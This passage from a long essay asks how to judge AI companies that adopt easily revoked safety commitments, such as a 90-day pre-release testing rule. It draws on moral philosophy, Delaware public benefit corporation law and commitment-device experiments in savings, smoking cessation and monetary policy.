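### The case for sincerity

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that only a good will is good without qualification, and that it loses none of its worth if bad luck prevents it from achieving anything. If he was right, the arrival of a rival does not reduce the credit Birch's founders deserve. But Kant added that a good will requires using every means in one's power, not merely wishing. Founders who could easily have made their rule harder to repeal, but didn't, may fall short of that standard.

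In *Moral Worth*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly (2002) distinguishes how right an action is from how much praise the person deserves for it. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant advised it. Kant's example is a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is profitable. He does the right thing by a kind of accident, since his reason has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for doing right when they act for the reasons that make the action right. Founders meet this condition if they adopt the 90-day rule because a dangerous system could hurt people, but not if they adopt it to attract recruits.

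Julia Markovits defends a similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010). She imagines a fanatical dog-lover who saves a drowning stranger but would have ignored him if his own dog had been there. In her view, the rescue still has moral worth because he acted for the right reasons on that occasion. Birch's founders could likewise deserve praise for adopting the rule even if they would have dropped it under pressure.

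Arpaly also thinks that people deserve more praise the more they care. She compares three people who help others. One would keep helping through a severe depression, another helps as long as she has no serious troubles of her own, and the third gives on a Sunday morning because a charity has phoned and her credit card is within reach of her bed. All three act for moral reasons, but they don't care equally deeply. Some sincere founders may therefore deserve more praise than others, and how they act under pressure helps to show which. But if Alder's and Birch's founders cared equally, they earned equal praise, whatever happened afterwards.

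Her account also bears on how much to blame the directors who gave in. The more concern it takes to do the right thing, the less indifference someone shows by failing to do it. If Birch would have gone bankrupt without the investor's money, its directors showed less indifference to the public than a board that repeals the same rule to gain a week's sales.

People who emphasise sincerity can also point to insincere promises, which are wrong before anyone breaks them. Kant described a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, believing he never can. He wrongs the lender when he takes the money, even if an unexpected inheritance later lets him pay it back. But an insincere promise is still binding. J. L. Austin, in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), classed it as an abuse of the procedure of promising, which does not make the promise void. So sincerity affects whether a company deserves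 praise for making a promise, but a company cannot escape the promise by admitting that it never meant it.

### The case for later conduct

The 90-day rule protects nobody when a board adopts it. It starts to matter when a system is ready for release and someone wants to release it sooner. People who judge companies by their conduct conclude that adopting the rule only prepares for the acts that deserve credit.

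Ordinary promises support this view. Arpaly describes Mary, who has promised to return a friend's book. It is freezing outside and Mary wants to finish her novel before her birthday, so she never posts the book. She cares about promises enough to feel guilty, but not enough to go to the post office. Her friend would be angrier to learn that Mary had never meant to return the book, but is unlikely to thank her for having meant to.

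This way of judging is harder to apply to Alder, whose clean record owes a great deal to luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when it is correct to judge someone morally for something that depends significantly on factors beyond their control. Thomas Nagel's *Moral luck* gives the example of a man who led a harmless life in Argentina but might have become a concentration camp officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930.

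Robert Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* retells a case from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that is even closer to that of the two companies. Two corrupt judges would each freely take a bribe if offered one. By chance, someone offers a bribe to only one of them, and he takes it. Most people would blame him more than his colleague, although only luck kept the colleague from doing the same.

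Nobody knows whether Alder resembles the lucky judge. Suppose 100 companies sincerely adopt the 90-day rule, and that under pressure 60 would keep it and 40 would drop it. Pressure reaches half of each group, so 30 companies make some sacrifice to keep the rule and 20 drop it. Another 20 would have dropped it but never face pressure, and outsiders can't tell them apart from the 30 untested companies that would have kept it. If conduct alone counts, the 20 companies that dropped the rule deserve far less credit than the 20 that would have dropped it under pressure.

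People who deny that luck can affect what anyone deserves think that pressure only reveals a company's character, so the two groups of 20 are morally equal. They seem right about character. But Birch's directors also exposed people to a system that nobody had finished examining, and Alder's directors have not. Blame is usually for something a person did, and it would be odd to blame Alder's directors for a vote they never held.

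Luck also affects judgments based on sincerity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel thought that luck affects every intention people form as well as the results of their actions. Founders with plenty of money and no competitors can sincerely adopt a strict rule without much effort. If Birch's founders had started a year later, with a rival already ahead of them, they might never have wanted the rule.

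Williams's best-known example, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a partly fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint without knowing how it will turn out. Only success could justify that choice to him. If he turns out to have no talent, his choice was a mistake, but an injury on the journey would leave the matter unsettled. Williams was writing about whether someone can justify a choice to himself, not whether he deserves praise, but the distinction between kinds of failure is still useful for companies. If Birch's founders had accepted money from an investor who was always likely to demand faster releases, the repeal would reflect badly on their plan. It would reflect on them much less if a war had closed the only qualified laboratory.

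### Whose sincerity counts in a company

People who call Birch sincere may mean its founders, its present directors or the company itself. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose a company's three directors agree that it should keep the 90-day rule only if the examinations find real dangers and the company can afford the delay.

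| | Do the examinations find real dangers? | Can the company afford the delay? | Keep the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the rule itself, they repeal it by two votes to one. If they vote on the two questions and accept whatever the answers imply, they keep it, although two of them would prefer to drop it. So to work out a company's position, outsiders need to know how it makes decisions as well as what its directors think.

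In a paper listed on the University of Vienna's *Publications* page, the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Niels de Haan go further and argue that a group can deserve praise even if none of its members does. They imagine a chocolate company whose policies forbid it to buy from suppliers who exploit farmers. Its employees enforce the policies only because they want their pay, but the company still stops buying from a supplier because the supplier exploits people. The company's concern for the farmers lies in its policies and in the powers it gives its staff, such as the chief operating officer's power to stop production without asking the board.

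In *Corporate Moral Credit*, the philosopher Grant Rozeboom reaches a similar result by treating a company's decision procedures as its motives. A chief executive may back a considerate policy to encourage innovation, and a finance chief may back it to reduce staff turnover. Once the policy takes hold, the company gives weight to the people it affects, whatever the executives' reasons were. Rozeboom points out that the company could replace the executives without changing how it operates. If he is right, a company can stay sincere after every founder has left, provided the staff still follow the founders' rules.

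Rozeboom also requires that the good procedures actually guide the action, and Alder's may not have. If its engineers always needed four months to finish a product after sending it to the laboratory, the 90-day wait never affected a release date. Alder would then have waited just as long without the rule, so it would deserve little credit for its five years of compliance.

Rozeboom considers the objection that a company's good motives may seem accidental if its people work mainly for pay, since little would stop them from changing its procedures. This objection applies directly to revocable commitments. He answers that a company with different procedures has different motives, and that how easily its motives can change does not affect the credit it deserves. Ordinary people would fail a stricter standard too, since nobody could show that they had good motives without any luck. Other philosophers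 disagree and require a motive that would persist in somewhat different circumstances. For the chocolate company, that might mean keeping its policy when cocoa prices rise or stockholders threaten to sell.

Rozeboom's answer works well for past actions, where it may not matter how easily a company's motives can change. If Birch held back three earlier products because of the rule, the later repeal does not make those delays less creditable. The answer works less well for trust, which he counts as part of moral credit, because anyone deciding whether to depend on a company needs to consider how easily its motives can change. In his example, a paper manufacturer agrees to pay for cleaning up a river and keeps paying when the work costs more than expected. If it acted out of real concern for the people nearby, they have good reason to trust it as a partner in future projects. But they would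 be unwise to rely on it next year if they knew its board could abolish the relevant procedures next week.

Turnover also complicates blame, because Birch's present directors never promised anything and may feel no obligation to the people who did. But a new finance director still has to pay interest on bonds that her predecessor issued, because the company borrowed the money. Likewise, if the 90-day rule was a promise, Birch still has to keep it, and anyone who joins the board becomes responsible for seeing that it does. New directors therefore can't claim credit for adopting the rule, but they can earn credit for keeping it and blame for dropping it.

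Sometimes no one person deserves much of the blame. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it. Pettit and others cite the case to show that a company can deserve blame for a disaster to which its staff contributed only small errors. Birch might have reached its decision in a similar way if its founder left the rule easy to repeal, a manager let the company run short of cash, and each director assumed that the others had read the laboratory's interim findings.

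### Easy exits and conditional intentions

So far, we have assumed that both companies' founders are sincere. In reality, outsiders have to judge sincerity from evidence, which may include the fact that the founders knowingly left the board an easy way out of the commitment.

Nearly every intention has unspoken conditions. Someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch does not intend to do so if her child is in hospital. This is a problem when the unspoken condition covers the situation the commitment was for. If Birch's founders privately meant to wait 90 days unless a rival got ahead, they intended to keep the rule only when keeping it was easy. Publishing an unconditional rule would then have misled people, even if the founders fully expected to follow it most of the time, whereas publishing the condition would have made the commitment weak but honest. In *Insincere Promises* (2005),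 a study of the law on fraudulent promises, Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass also point out that a person may lack any intention to keep a promise without intending to break it. Founders who never thought about what they would do under pressure could be in that position.

A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka suggests that some founders cannot sincerely intend to keep a rule they can easily escape. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. He pays in the morning if they had the intention, whether or not they later drink. Kavka thought the money would be very hard to win, because by the afternoon there would be no reason left to drink, and anyone who foresees this can't simply decide to intend it.

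A company that adopts a safety rule only for publicity is in much the same position. It gets its favourable press on the day of the announcement, and it will have no reason to keep the rule when the rule becomes expensive. Its founders can announce the rule, but if they understand their situation they can hardly intend to follow it. Founders who want to protect the public can sincerely intend to keep a rule that their board could easily repeal, because a rival's launch doesn't remove their reason for having a dangerous system examined.

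An easy exit is therefore evidence that the founders intended to keep the commitment only under some conditions, but it is often not very strong evidence. Founders may keep an easy exit because they fear being locked into a mistake, because their lawyers advise it, or because nobody thought about amendments. It is stronger evidence if the founders foresaw the kind of pressure that later came, could easily have made the rule harder to repeal, and told the public the rule was firm.

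Their other conduct can help settle the matter. In *Corporate Sincerity*, Rozeboom (2025) proposes that a company is sincere when the values it means to express actually guide what it says or does. One of his examples is Hobby Lobby, an American retailer that sought a religious exemption from paying for some forms of contraception for its employees. Supporters noted that its shops closed on Sundays and that it gave widely to religious charities, while critics pointed to its part in smuggling historical artefacts out of Iraq. For Birch, comparable evidence might be whether its founders ever delayed a product before the crisis, or argued against taking the investor's money.

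### What a company owes when it drops a commitment

Even if Birch's directors had no realistic alternative to repealing the rule, they may still owe something to the people who relied on it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that people who lead others to expect something have duties even if they never promised it. If they have good reason to think the others will suffer a significant loss when it doesn't happen, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A timely warning or compensation may be enough. A promise creates a stronger duty. Someone who assures another person that he will do something must do it, unless that person releases him or he has a special justification.

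Even if the 90-day rule was only a published resolution, Birch should have warned people that it was about to change. Hospitals or banks that planned to use the product because a laboratory would have examined it needed more than a day to reconsider. Birch also owes them an explanation. Without one, they cannot tell whether the directors faced bankruptcy or merely wanted to beat a rival to market, so they cannot judge how far to rely on the company's other rules.

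Birch may also have to repair some of the damage. Its directors could let the laboratory finish the examination, publish the results, and withdraw the product if it proves dangerous. They could also reinstate the rule once the investor's money arrives. Employees who had accepted lower pay because of the rule might have a claim to compensation. None of this would undo a serious accident that happened in the meantime, so later repair cannot replace keeping a rule that guards against irreversible harm.

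It is less clear whether the company owes an apology. Rozeboom discusses philosophers who think that resentment is a kind of demand for apology and recompense. He doubts this, because people often have good reason to resent someone when it would be out of place to demand anything of them. But the duties to give notice and reasons do not depend on whether anyone is to blame. Hindriks and de Haan describe a hospital that cannot treat all its patients because an unprecedented pandemic has made its staff ill. In their view, neither the hospital nor its staff is at fault. The patients still need to know to seek treatment elsewhere.

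### The verdicts on Alder and Birch

People who judge a commitment by the company's sincerity and people who judge it by the company's later conduct are often answering different questions, and they could agree on most of the answers.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| How much praise do the founders deserve for adopting the rule? | As much as their concern for the public warrants | The same, if they cared as much |
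| How far should people trust the company now? | About as far as on the day it adopted the rule | Much less, until it restores the rule and keeps it at some cost |
| What does the company owe? | To follow the rule, or to give notice and reasons before changing it | Reasons, and repair for those who relied on the rule, since a day's notice was too short |

Five quiet years add little to Alder's trustworthiness, although it could easily present them as a record of keeping its word.

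If a leaked memo showed that Alder's present directors had agreed to repeal the rule as soon as a serious rival appeared, everyone should trust Alder about as little as Birch. But people who accept moral luck would still blame Birch's directors more, because only they released a system before the examination was over. People who reject moral luck would say that both boards deserve the same judgement, and that Alder's directors just never faced a serious rival. Further evidence about the company could not settle this disagreement, because the memo already shows how Alder would have behaved.

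## How hard Delaware law makes it to abandon a public purpose

Founders who want the law to hold their company to a mission usually form a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's business. Delaware created the form in 2013, and Delaware News' *Governor Markell Signs Public Benefit Corporation Legislation* (2013) presented it as "socially conscious" and run for more people than its stockholders. A company can abandon its purpose by voting to stop being a PBC, or neglect it while remaining one.

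### What directors have to do

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law, requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit can be almost any positive effect on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such, and reducing a harm also counts. The founders choose the wording, and the statute doesn't require any official to approve it.

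Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit, but it assigns them no weights. Suppose a board can release an AI system now and earn $100 million, or test it for another three months and earn $80 million. It may choose either, because the statute doesn't set how much profit a given reduction in risk is worth.

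The same section protects directors whichever way they decide. A director satisfies her duties if her decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Courts give ordinary business decisions similar deference. Directors also owe no duty to the people the purpose is meant to benefit.

A director who neglects the public purpose is also unlikely to pay damages. Delaware lets a charter free directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the three interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself create a conflict. So a director can neglect the public purpose and still be acting in good faith under the law. Before 2020,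 directors had the section 365(c) protection only if the charter granted it, but the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) made it the default.

At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore chooses the standards and also judges the company against them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check it, although its charter or bylaws can require both. According to the law firm Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), many other states are stricter and require public annual reports, third-party evaluations or a director responsible for the benefit.

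### Who can take the board to court

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and under section 367 they must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Stockholders of a private PBC worth $50 billion would therefore need $1 billion of its stock to sue, but only $2 million once it went public.

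Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* points out that investors in an ordinary Delaware company face no such minimum when they bring a derivative suit, which a stockholder files on the company's behalf. The original PBC statute set the minimum for derivative suits, and the 2020 act extended it to every type of action.

This section lets a company's investors sue to enforce its public mission, but not its employees, its customers or people endangered by its products. It gives state officials no role either. The attorneys general who set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring relied on their authority over its nonprofit parent.

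The stake requirement also protects directors who put the mission first. An investor who thinks the board gave too little weight to profit must meet the same 2 percent or $2 million minimum, and must then show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision that no reasonable person would make.

### The falling vote

Amendments to the statute have made it progressively easier to become a PBC and to stop being one. The voting thresholds below are fractions of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

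| In force from | To become a PBC | To leave, or to change the stated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | 90 percent of each class of stock, voting or non-voting | Two thirds of each class, voting or non-voting |
| August 2015 | Two thirds of the voting stock | Two thirds of the voting stock |
| July 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock |

The 2013 figures come from the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 47* (2013). Some later accounts get one of them wrong, including Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), a client alert from a Delaware law firm. It gives 90 percent as the original threshold both for becoming a public benefit corporation and for ceasing to be one, but the act required 90 percent only for becoming one.

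The entry vote never applied to a company that had not yet received payment for its stock. Founders have always been able to start a PBC by writing the purpose into the first charter, before they have outside investors to persuade. Adopting the form at that stage requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of their sincerity.

The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 75* (2015) made the 2015 change, but its official summary gives no reason for it. Potter Anderson attributes the change partly to doubts that companies could win a 90 percent vote, and partly to a wish for more companies to use the form. Under the 90 percent rule, the holders of just over a tenth of any class could block a company from adopting the form, even by not voting. Potter Anderson links the 2020 change to growing interest in the social effects of business, and says it made the form easier for companies to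 adopt.

These are reasons for making it easier to enter, but both acts also made it easier to leave. Perhaps investors will agree to a public purpose more readily if they know they can abandon it, much as Sykes argued that trade negotiators offer more when they can withdraw. Neither the bill summaries nor Potter Anderson makes that argument.

The 2015 act still required a two-thirds vote to drop a public purpose but stopped counting each class of shares separately. Under the 2013 rule, a foundation that owned a small class of non-voting shares could keep the company from dropping its purpose. After 2015, the foundation had no vote on the matter unless the charter gave it one.

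Until 2020, a stockholder who opposed becoming a PBC could ask for an appraisal, in which a court determines the fair value of the shares and the company pays it. *Analysis of the 2015 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (Wolters and Honaker, 2015) explains that the 2015 act largely withdrew this right from holders of listed or widely held stock, who can usually just sell. Stockholders who bought shares because of the mission, and then lost a vote to delete it from the charter, never had this right.

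The 2020 act took effect as soon as the governor signed it and applied to existing PBCs. Founders who had relied on the statutory two-thirds rule since 2014 lost it without any vote by their stockholders. The state legislature can therefore also loosen a company's commitment, unless the company has written the protection into its own charter.

### Writing a higher bar into the charter

A PBC that wants to delete its purpose now follows the same procedure as any company amending its charter. Section 242 of the Delaware Code, *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, requires the board to adopt a resolution proposing the change and declaring it advisable. The holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* notes that stockholders cannot start the process or amend the charter against the board's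 will. Directors who believe in the purpose can therefore block its removal until the stockholders replace them.

Section 102(b)(4) also allows the charter to require more than a majority vote for any corporate action, or a separate vote by one class of shares. A class already gets a separate vote by law on any amendment that would harm its own powers, preferences or special rights. But deleting a public purpose affects every share alike, so a class would probably need a charter provision to have a veto.

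If a charter requires more than a majority vote to change the public purpose, section 242(b)(4) requires the same greater vote to change that clause. A bare majority therefore can't delete a two-thirds clause and then delete the purpose.

Suppose a PBC called Cedar has 100 million voting shares with one vote each. A charitable foundation holds 10 million of them as a separate class. Cedar's board proposes deleting its public purpose, and the stockholders vote as follows.

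| Holder | Shares (millions) | For | Against | Not voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 55 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Employees | 20 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| Small stockholders | 15 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Foundation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 27 | 15 |

Of the 85 million votes cast, 68 percent favour deletion, but whether it passes depends on the rule.

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
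| Statute alone | 50,000,001 | Passes |
| Two-thirds clause in the charter | 66,666,667 | Fails by 8,666,667 votes |
| Separate class vote as well as the statutory majority | 50,000,001 overall, including 5,000,001 of the foundation's 10 million | Fails, since the foundation is opposed |

The same ballot would have failed under the statute itself at any time before July 2020. Under the 2013 rule it would have failed in both classes, because the foundation's class opposed it and only 64 percent of the other class supported it.

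Fundraising can weaken a two-thirds clause, as it did the imaginary company's research clause. If Cedar sells 26 million new shares to investors who want to drop the purpose, it will have 126 million shares, and two thirds of that is 84 million. The new investors' 26 million votes and the 58 million existing votes for dropping the purpose add up to exactly 84 million. If the charter already authorises enough shares, the board can issue them without asking the stockholders. The foundation keeps its veto after the sale, because nobody else can buy votes in its class unless the company issues more shares of that class.

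Founders who want a firm commitment can make one, but they have to write it into the charter. Anthropic's charter, for example, sets special thresholds for changes to its trust. A company that adopts the same legal form but keeps the statutory majority vote has made a much weaker commitment, although both can call themselves public benefit corporations.

### Leaving without amending the charter

Cedar's funds may not need to amend the charter, because they could merge the company into another one that has no public purpose. The Delaware Code (2024) requires a majority of the outstanding voting stock to approve a merger, and the funds and their allies have 58 million votes. Before 2020, the statute required a two-thirds vote for a merger that would turn a PBC's shares into shares of a conventional company. Now that protection has to come from the charter, and a two-thirds clause that mentions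 only amendments may not cover a merger.

Cedar could also convert into another type of business, such as a limited liability company, or into a corporation of another state. Section 266, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, requires approval from a majority of the outstanding voting stock. For a company formed before August 2022, any charter restriction on mergers is presumed to cover conversions too. A company formed since then can't count on that presumption, so its lawyers should name conversions in the restriction.

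A company keeps its debts and contracts when it converts. If Cedar had signed a contract with a hospital to test its systems, the hospital could still enforce the contract after Cedar moved to another state. Cedar's public purpose isn't protected in this way, because the converted company's founding document doesn't have to include it.

The remaining way to abandon the purpose is to sell the company's assets. Under section 271 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, the board may sell substantially everything the company owns with the approval of a majority of the outstanding voting stock. If Cedar sold its AI systems to a conventional company this way, it would still be a PBC with the same purpose, but it would own only the proceeds. A careful charter would therefore apply the higher vote to amendments, mergers, conversions and major sales.

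Delaware law is stricter with charities than with PBCs. Section 266 does not authorise a charitable corporation without stockholders to convert if converting would end or impair its charitable status. The PBC subchapter also bars nonprofit corporations without stockholders from merging with a PBC. A PBC's purpose has no equivalent protection, since a PBC is a business that its stockholders own.

### Veeva and xAI

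Veeva Systems, a software maker, became the first listed company to convert to a PBC in February 2021, about half a year after Delaware lowered the required vote from two-thirds to a majority. Its stockholders had approved the change in January with about 99 percent of the votes cast. That figure doesn't show whether the lower threshold made a difference, because the statute measures support against all outstanding voting stock. At 99 percent support, Veeva would have met the old requirement if holders of slightly more than 67 percent of the voting power voted.

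Veeva's stockholders gave up little when they voted to make it a public benefit corporation. Its stated public benefit is to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. A software company would want productive customers and good staff anyway, so the vote is weak evidence of whether investors would accept a purpose that costs them money.

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, went the other way, under Nevada's separate benefit corporation law. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024, little more than a year after it was set up. The company had not announced the change. Musk was then suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission.

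As a private company, xAI did not have to publish a vote count, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone objected. Delaware's statute requires a public benefit corporation (PBC) to notify its stockholders of a vote to give up that status, but not to notify the public. A public notice rule would at least have let xAI's employees and customers know about the change at the time.

### Permission or obligation

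Sceptics regard the PBC form as little more than permission to pursue a mission, and some lawyers described it that way to clients in 2013. Richards, Layton & Finger (2013) wrote that directors "would be entitled to consider other interests", and Akin Gump's *2013 Changes to Delaware Corporate and LLC Law* (2013) used similar language. The statute's wording is stronger, since the board "shall" manage the company in a way that balances the three interests. But a duty that assigns no weights to those interests, rarely leads to damages and can be enforced only by investors is close to a permission in practice.

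The reply is that directors of ordinary companies don't have this permission. Potter Anderson cites *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 Delaware case about the classified advertising site craigslist. Craigslist's controlling stockholders had adopted a defence against eBay, which owned a minority stake, partly to preserve the site's culture of public service. The court struck the defence down, reasoning that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. According to Potter Anderson, directors may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so also serves the stockholders' long-term wealth.

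This difference matters little in everyday decisions. A conventional board that delays a product for safety testing can usually argue that an accident would ruin the company's reputation, and courts seldom second-guess the decision. The PBC form matters more when directors want to admit that a decision will make stockholders poorer, even in the long run. A conventional board that admitted this would risk a lawsuit, whereas a PBC's board could defend the decision as part of its balancing duty.

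A public purpose may also matter when someone wants to buy the company. Suppose one bidder offers $10 billion for Cedar and plans to close its safety team, and another offers $9 billion and would keep the team. The board of a conventional corporation selling for cash would generally have to take the higher price. Cedar's board has a good argument for recommending the lower one. But a merger also needs approval from a majority of the voting stock, and stockholders who would receive a tenth less can vote it down.

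Both sides are partly right, because the PBC form protects directors who want to pursue the mission but does very little to make reluctant directors pursue it. The form can still affect how much blame reluctant directors deserve. Directors of a conventional company who drop a safety measure can plead that the law required them to put stockholders first, but a PBC's directors can't, because the law allowed them to keep the measure even at some cost to profit.

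## Whether rules that can be undone still hold

Shareholders with a majority of a public benefit corporation's voting stock can delete its public purpose unless the charter sets a stricter requirement, and directors who neglect that purpose face little legal risk. Some rules that are just as easy to drop on paper still last for decades. Researchers have measured how well such rules hold for people trying to save money or quit smoking and for governments that hand control of interest rates to a central bank, two settings where the results are easy to count.

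### Savers who can leave at any time

Thaler and Benartzi (2004), in *Save More Tomorrow*, designed a programme for American workers who meant to save more for retirement but never got round to it. Members agreed, well before their next pay rise, that their contributions to a 401(k), a retirement account funded from their wages, would increase with each rise up to a set maximum. Their take-home pay therefore didn't fall, and they could leave at any time. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) did not count the programme as a binding commitment, because a member could undo it by filling in a single form.

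At the first company to try Thaler and Benartzi's savings programme, a manufacturer, an adviser met 286 workers and typically suggested that they save an extra 5 percent of their pay at once. Only 79 agreed. The other 207 were then offered the programme, and 162 of them (78 percent) joined. After four pay rises, 80 percent of those members were still in it. Members' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. Those who left mostly kept the rate they had reached and only stopped the next increase.

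These workers were not assigned to the programme at random, so some might have saved more without it. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such rules hold less well for people who never chose them. It covers employers that raised contributions automatically unless a worker opted out. Across 21 plans, only 43 percent of workers accepted the increase on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. At two firms that already had automatic enrolment, adding automatic increases raised long-run saving by just 0.2 percent of income. Many workers would have raised their contributions anyway, and others changed jobs or withdrew the money.

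Acceptance varied by plan and was higher, at around 60 percent, in plans run by the investment firm Vanguard. But the difference between workers who signed up for the rule and workers who were placed under it resembles the difference between a company's founders and the directors who replace them.

### Locked accounts and forfeited deposits

Three experiments in the Philippines tested stricter commitments. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank to offer 710 clients an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 clients (28 percent) opened one. Clients could withdraw early only with a hospital bill, a death certificate for a relative, or official proof of having moved away, and none did so in the first six months.

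After a year, the average balance of everyone offered the account, including those who declined, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than that of a control group, a gain equal to about 81 percent of their earlier savings. The evidence for the average gain was weaker when Ashraf and colleagues compared these clients with others whom the bank had only encouraged to save. Half of the new accounts never received a second deposit, since the lock prevented withdrawals but didn't require deposits. When 110 accounts reached their unlocking date, the owners of 109 left the money in them.

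Giné and colleagues offered smokers a contract under which they paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and the bank gave it to charity if they failed. Of the smokers offered the contract, 11 percent signed, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income. Two thirds of those who signed failed the test. But in a surprise test six months after the deposits had been returned or given to charity, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which between 9 and 15 percent had quit.

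In *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018), clients of another Philippine bank promised regular deposits towards a goal such as school fees, and chose how much they would forfeit to charity if they stopped. Offering this account raised bank savings by 429 pesos on average, about three times as much as offering an account with a simple lock. But 55 percent of those who opened one defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaulters made no deposit after the opening one.

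| Commitment | Cost of backing out | Joined, of those offered | Kept to it, of those who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save More Tomorrow | One form | 78% | 80% still members after four pay rises |
| Locked account | None for not depositing, but savings stay locked | 28% | 50% made a second deposit |
| Smokers' contract | The whole deposit | 11% | 34% passed the test at six months |
| Instalment account | 150 to 300 pesos | 27% | 45% finished the plan |

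The table shows that people can keep a commitment they can drop without penalty and break one even when doing so costs them a day's wage. This is partly because members of Save More Tomorrow had to act only if they wanted to stop, while John's clients had to find money every week or fortnight to continue. The table doesn't show that soft commitments work better than hard ones, because giving up nicotine is harder than letting a payroll office save one's next raise.

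Company commitments also differ in whether they last without further effort. A charter clause that gives outsiders the right to elect directors stays in force until somebody organises a vote to remove it. A pledge to test every new system before release requires expensive work each time, and managers can break it by neglecting that work. But inertia protects a company's rules less than it protects a worker's pension contributions, because a company has lawyers and investors whose job includes finding rules that cost money.

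John also found that the savers who best understood their own weakness were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Her explanation is that people who only partly understand their weakness choose a penalty that seems large enough at the time but turns out to be too small. Most of the defaulters presumably meant to save, or they would not have signed a contract that could only cost them money. Similarly, a company that adopts a weak pledge and breaks it a year later may have been insincere, or it may have been sincere but overconfident.

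Savers can't rewrite the contract once the bank has it, and few people want them to fail. Governments are more like companies in both respects, since they make the rules they follow and face constant lobbying to loosen them.

### Why a government can't simply promise low inflation

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government that sincerely wants low inflation may not deliver it. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so the government is tempted to cause it. Workers and firms foresee this and agree on higher wages. The country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs.

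Robert Barro and David Gordon turned the argument into a model in 1983. In a simplified version, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than expected, so y = π − πᵉ. The government wants output 4 percent above normal and zero inflation, and its loss each year is π² + (y − 4)².

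| What people expect | What the government does | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps its promise of 0% | 0% | 16 |
| 0% | Breaks it and chooses 2% | 2% | 8 |
| 4% | Chooses 4% | 0% | 32 |

If people believe the promise, the government does best by breaking it. They therefore stop believing it and expect 4 percent, the lowest rate that the government would have no reason to exceed. The government's loss is then 32, twice what it would be if it could bind itself to zero.

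Barro and Gordon also showed that a government can sometimes keep a promise of low inflation without a law that binds it. Suppose that breaking the promise makes people expect 4 percent inflation the following year. Breaking it lowers the government's losses by 8 this year (from 16 to 8) but raises them by 16 next year (from 16 to 32). The government therefore keeps its word if it gives next year more than half the weight it gives this year. A government with an election in three months may give next year less weight than that, and so may an AI company that believes its next product launch will decide whether it survives.

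### A bank that the government can overrule

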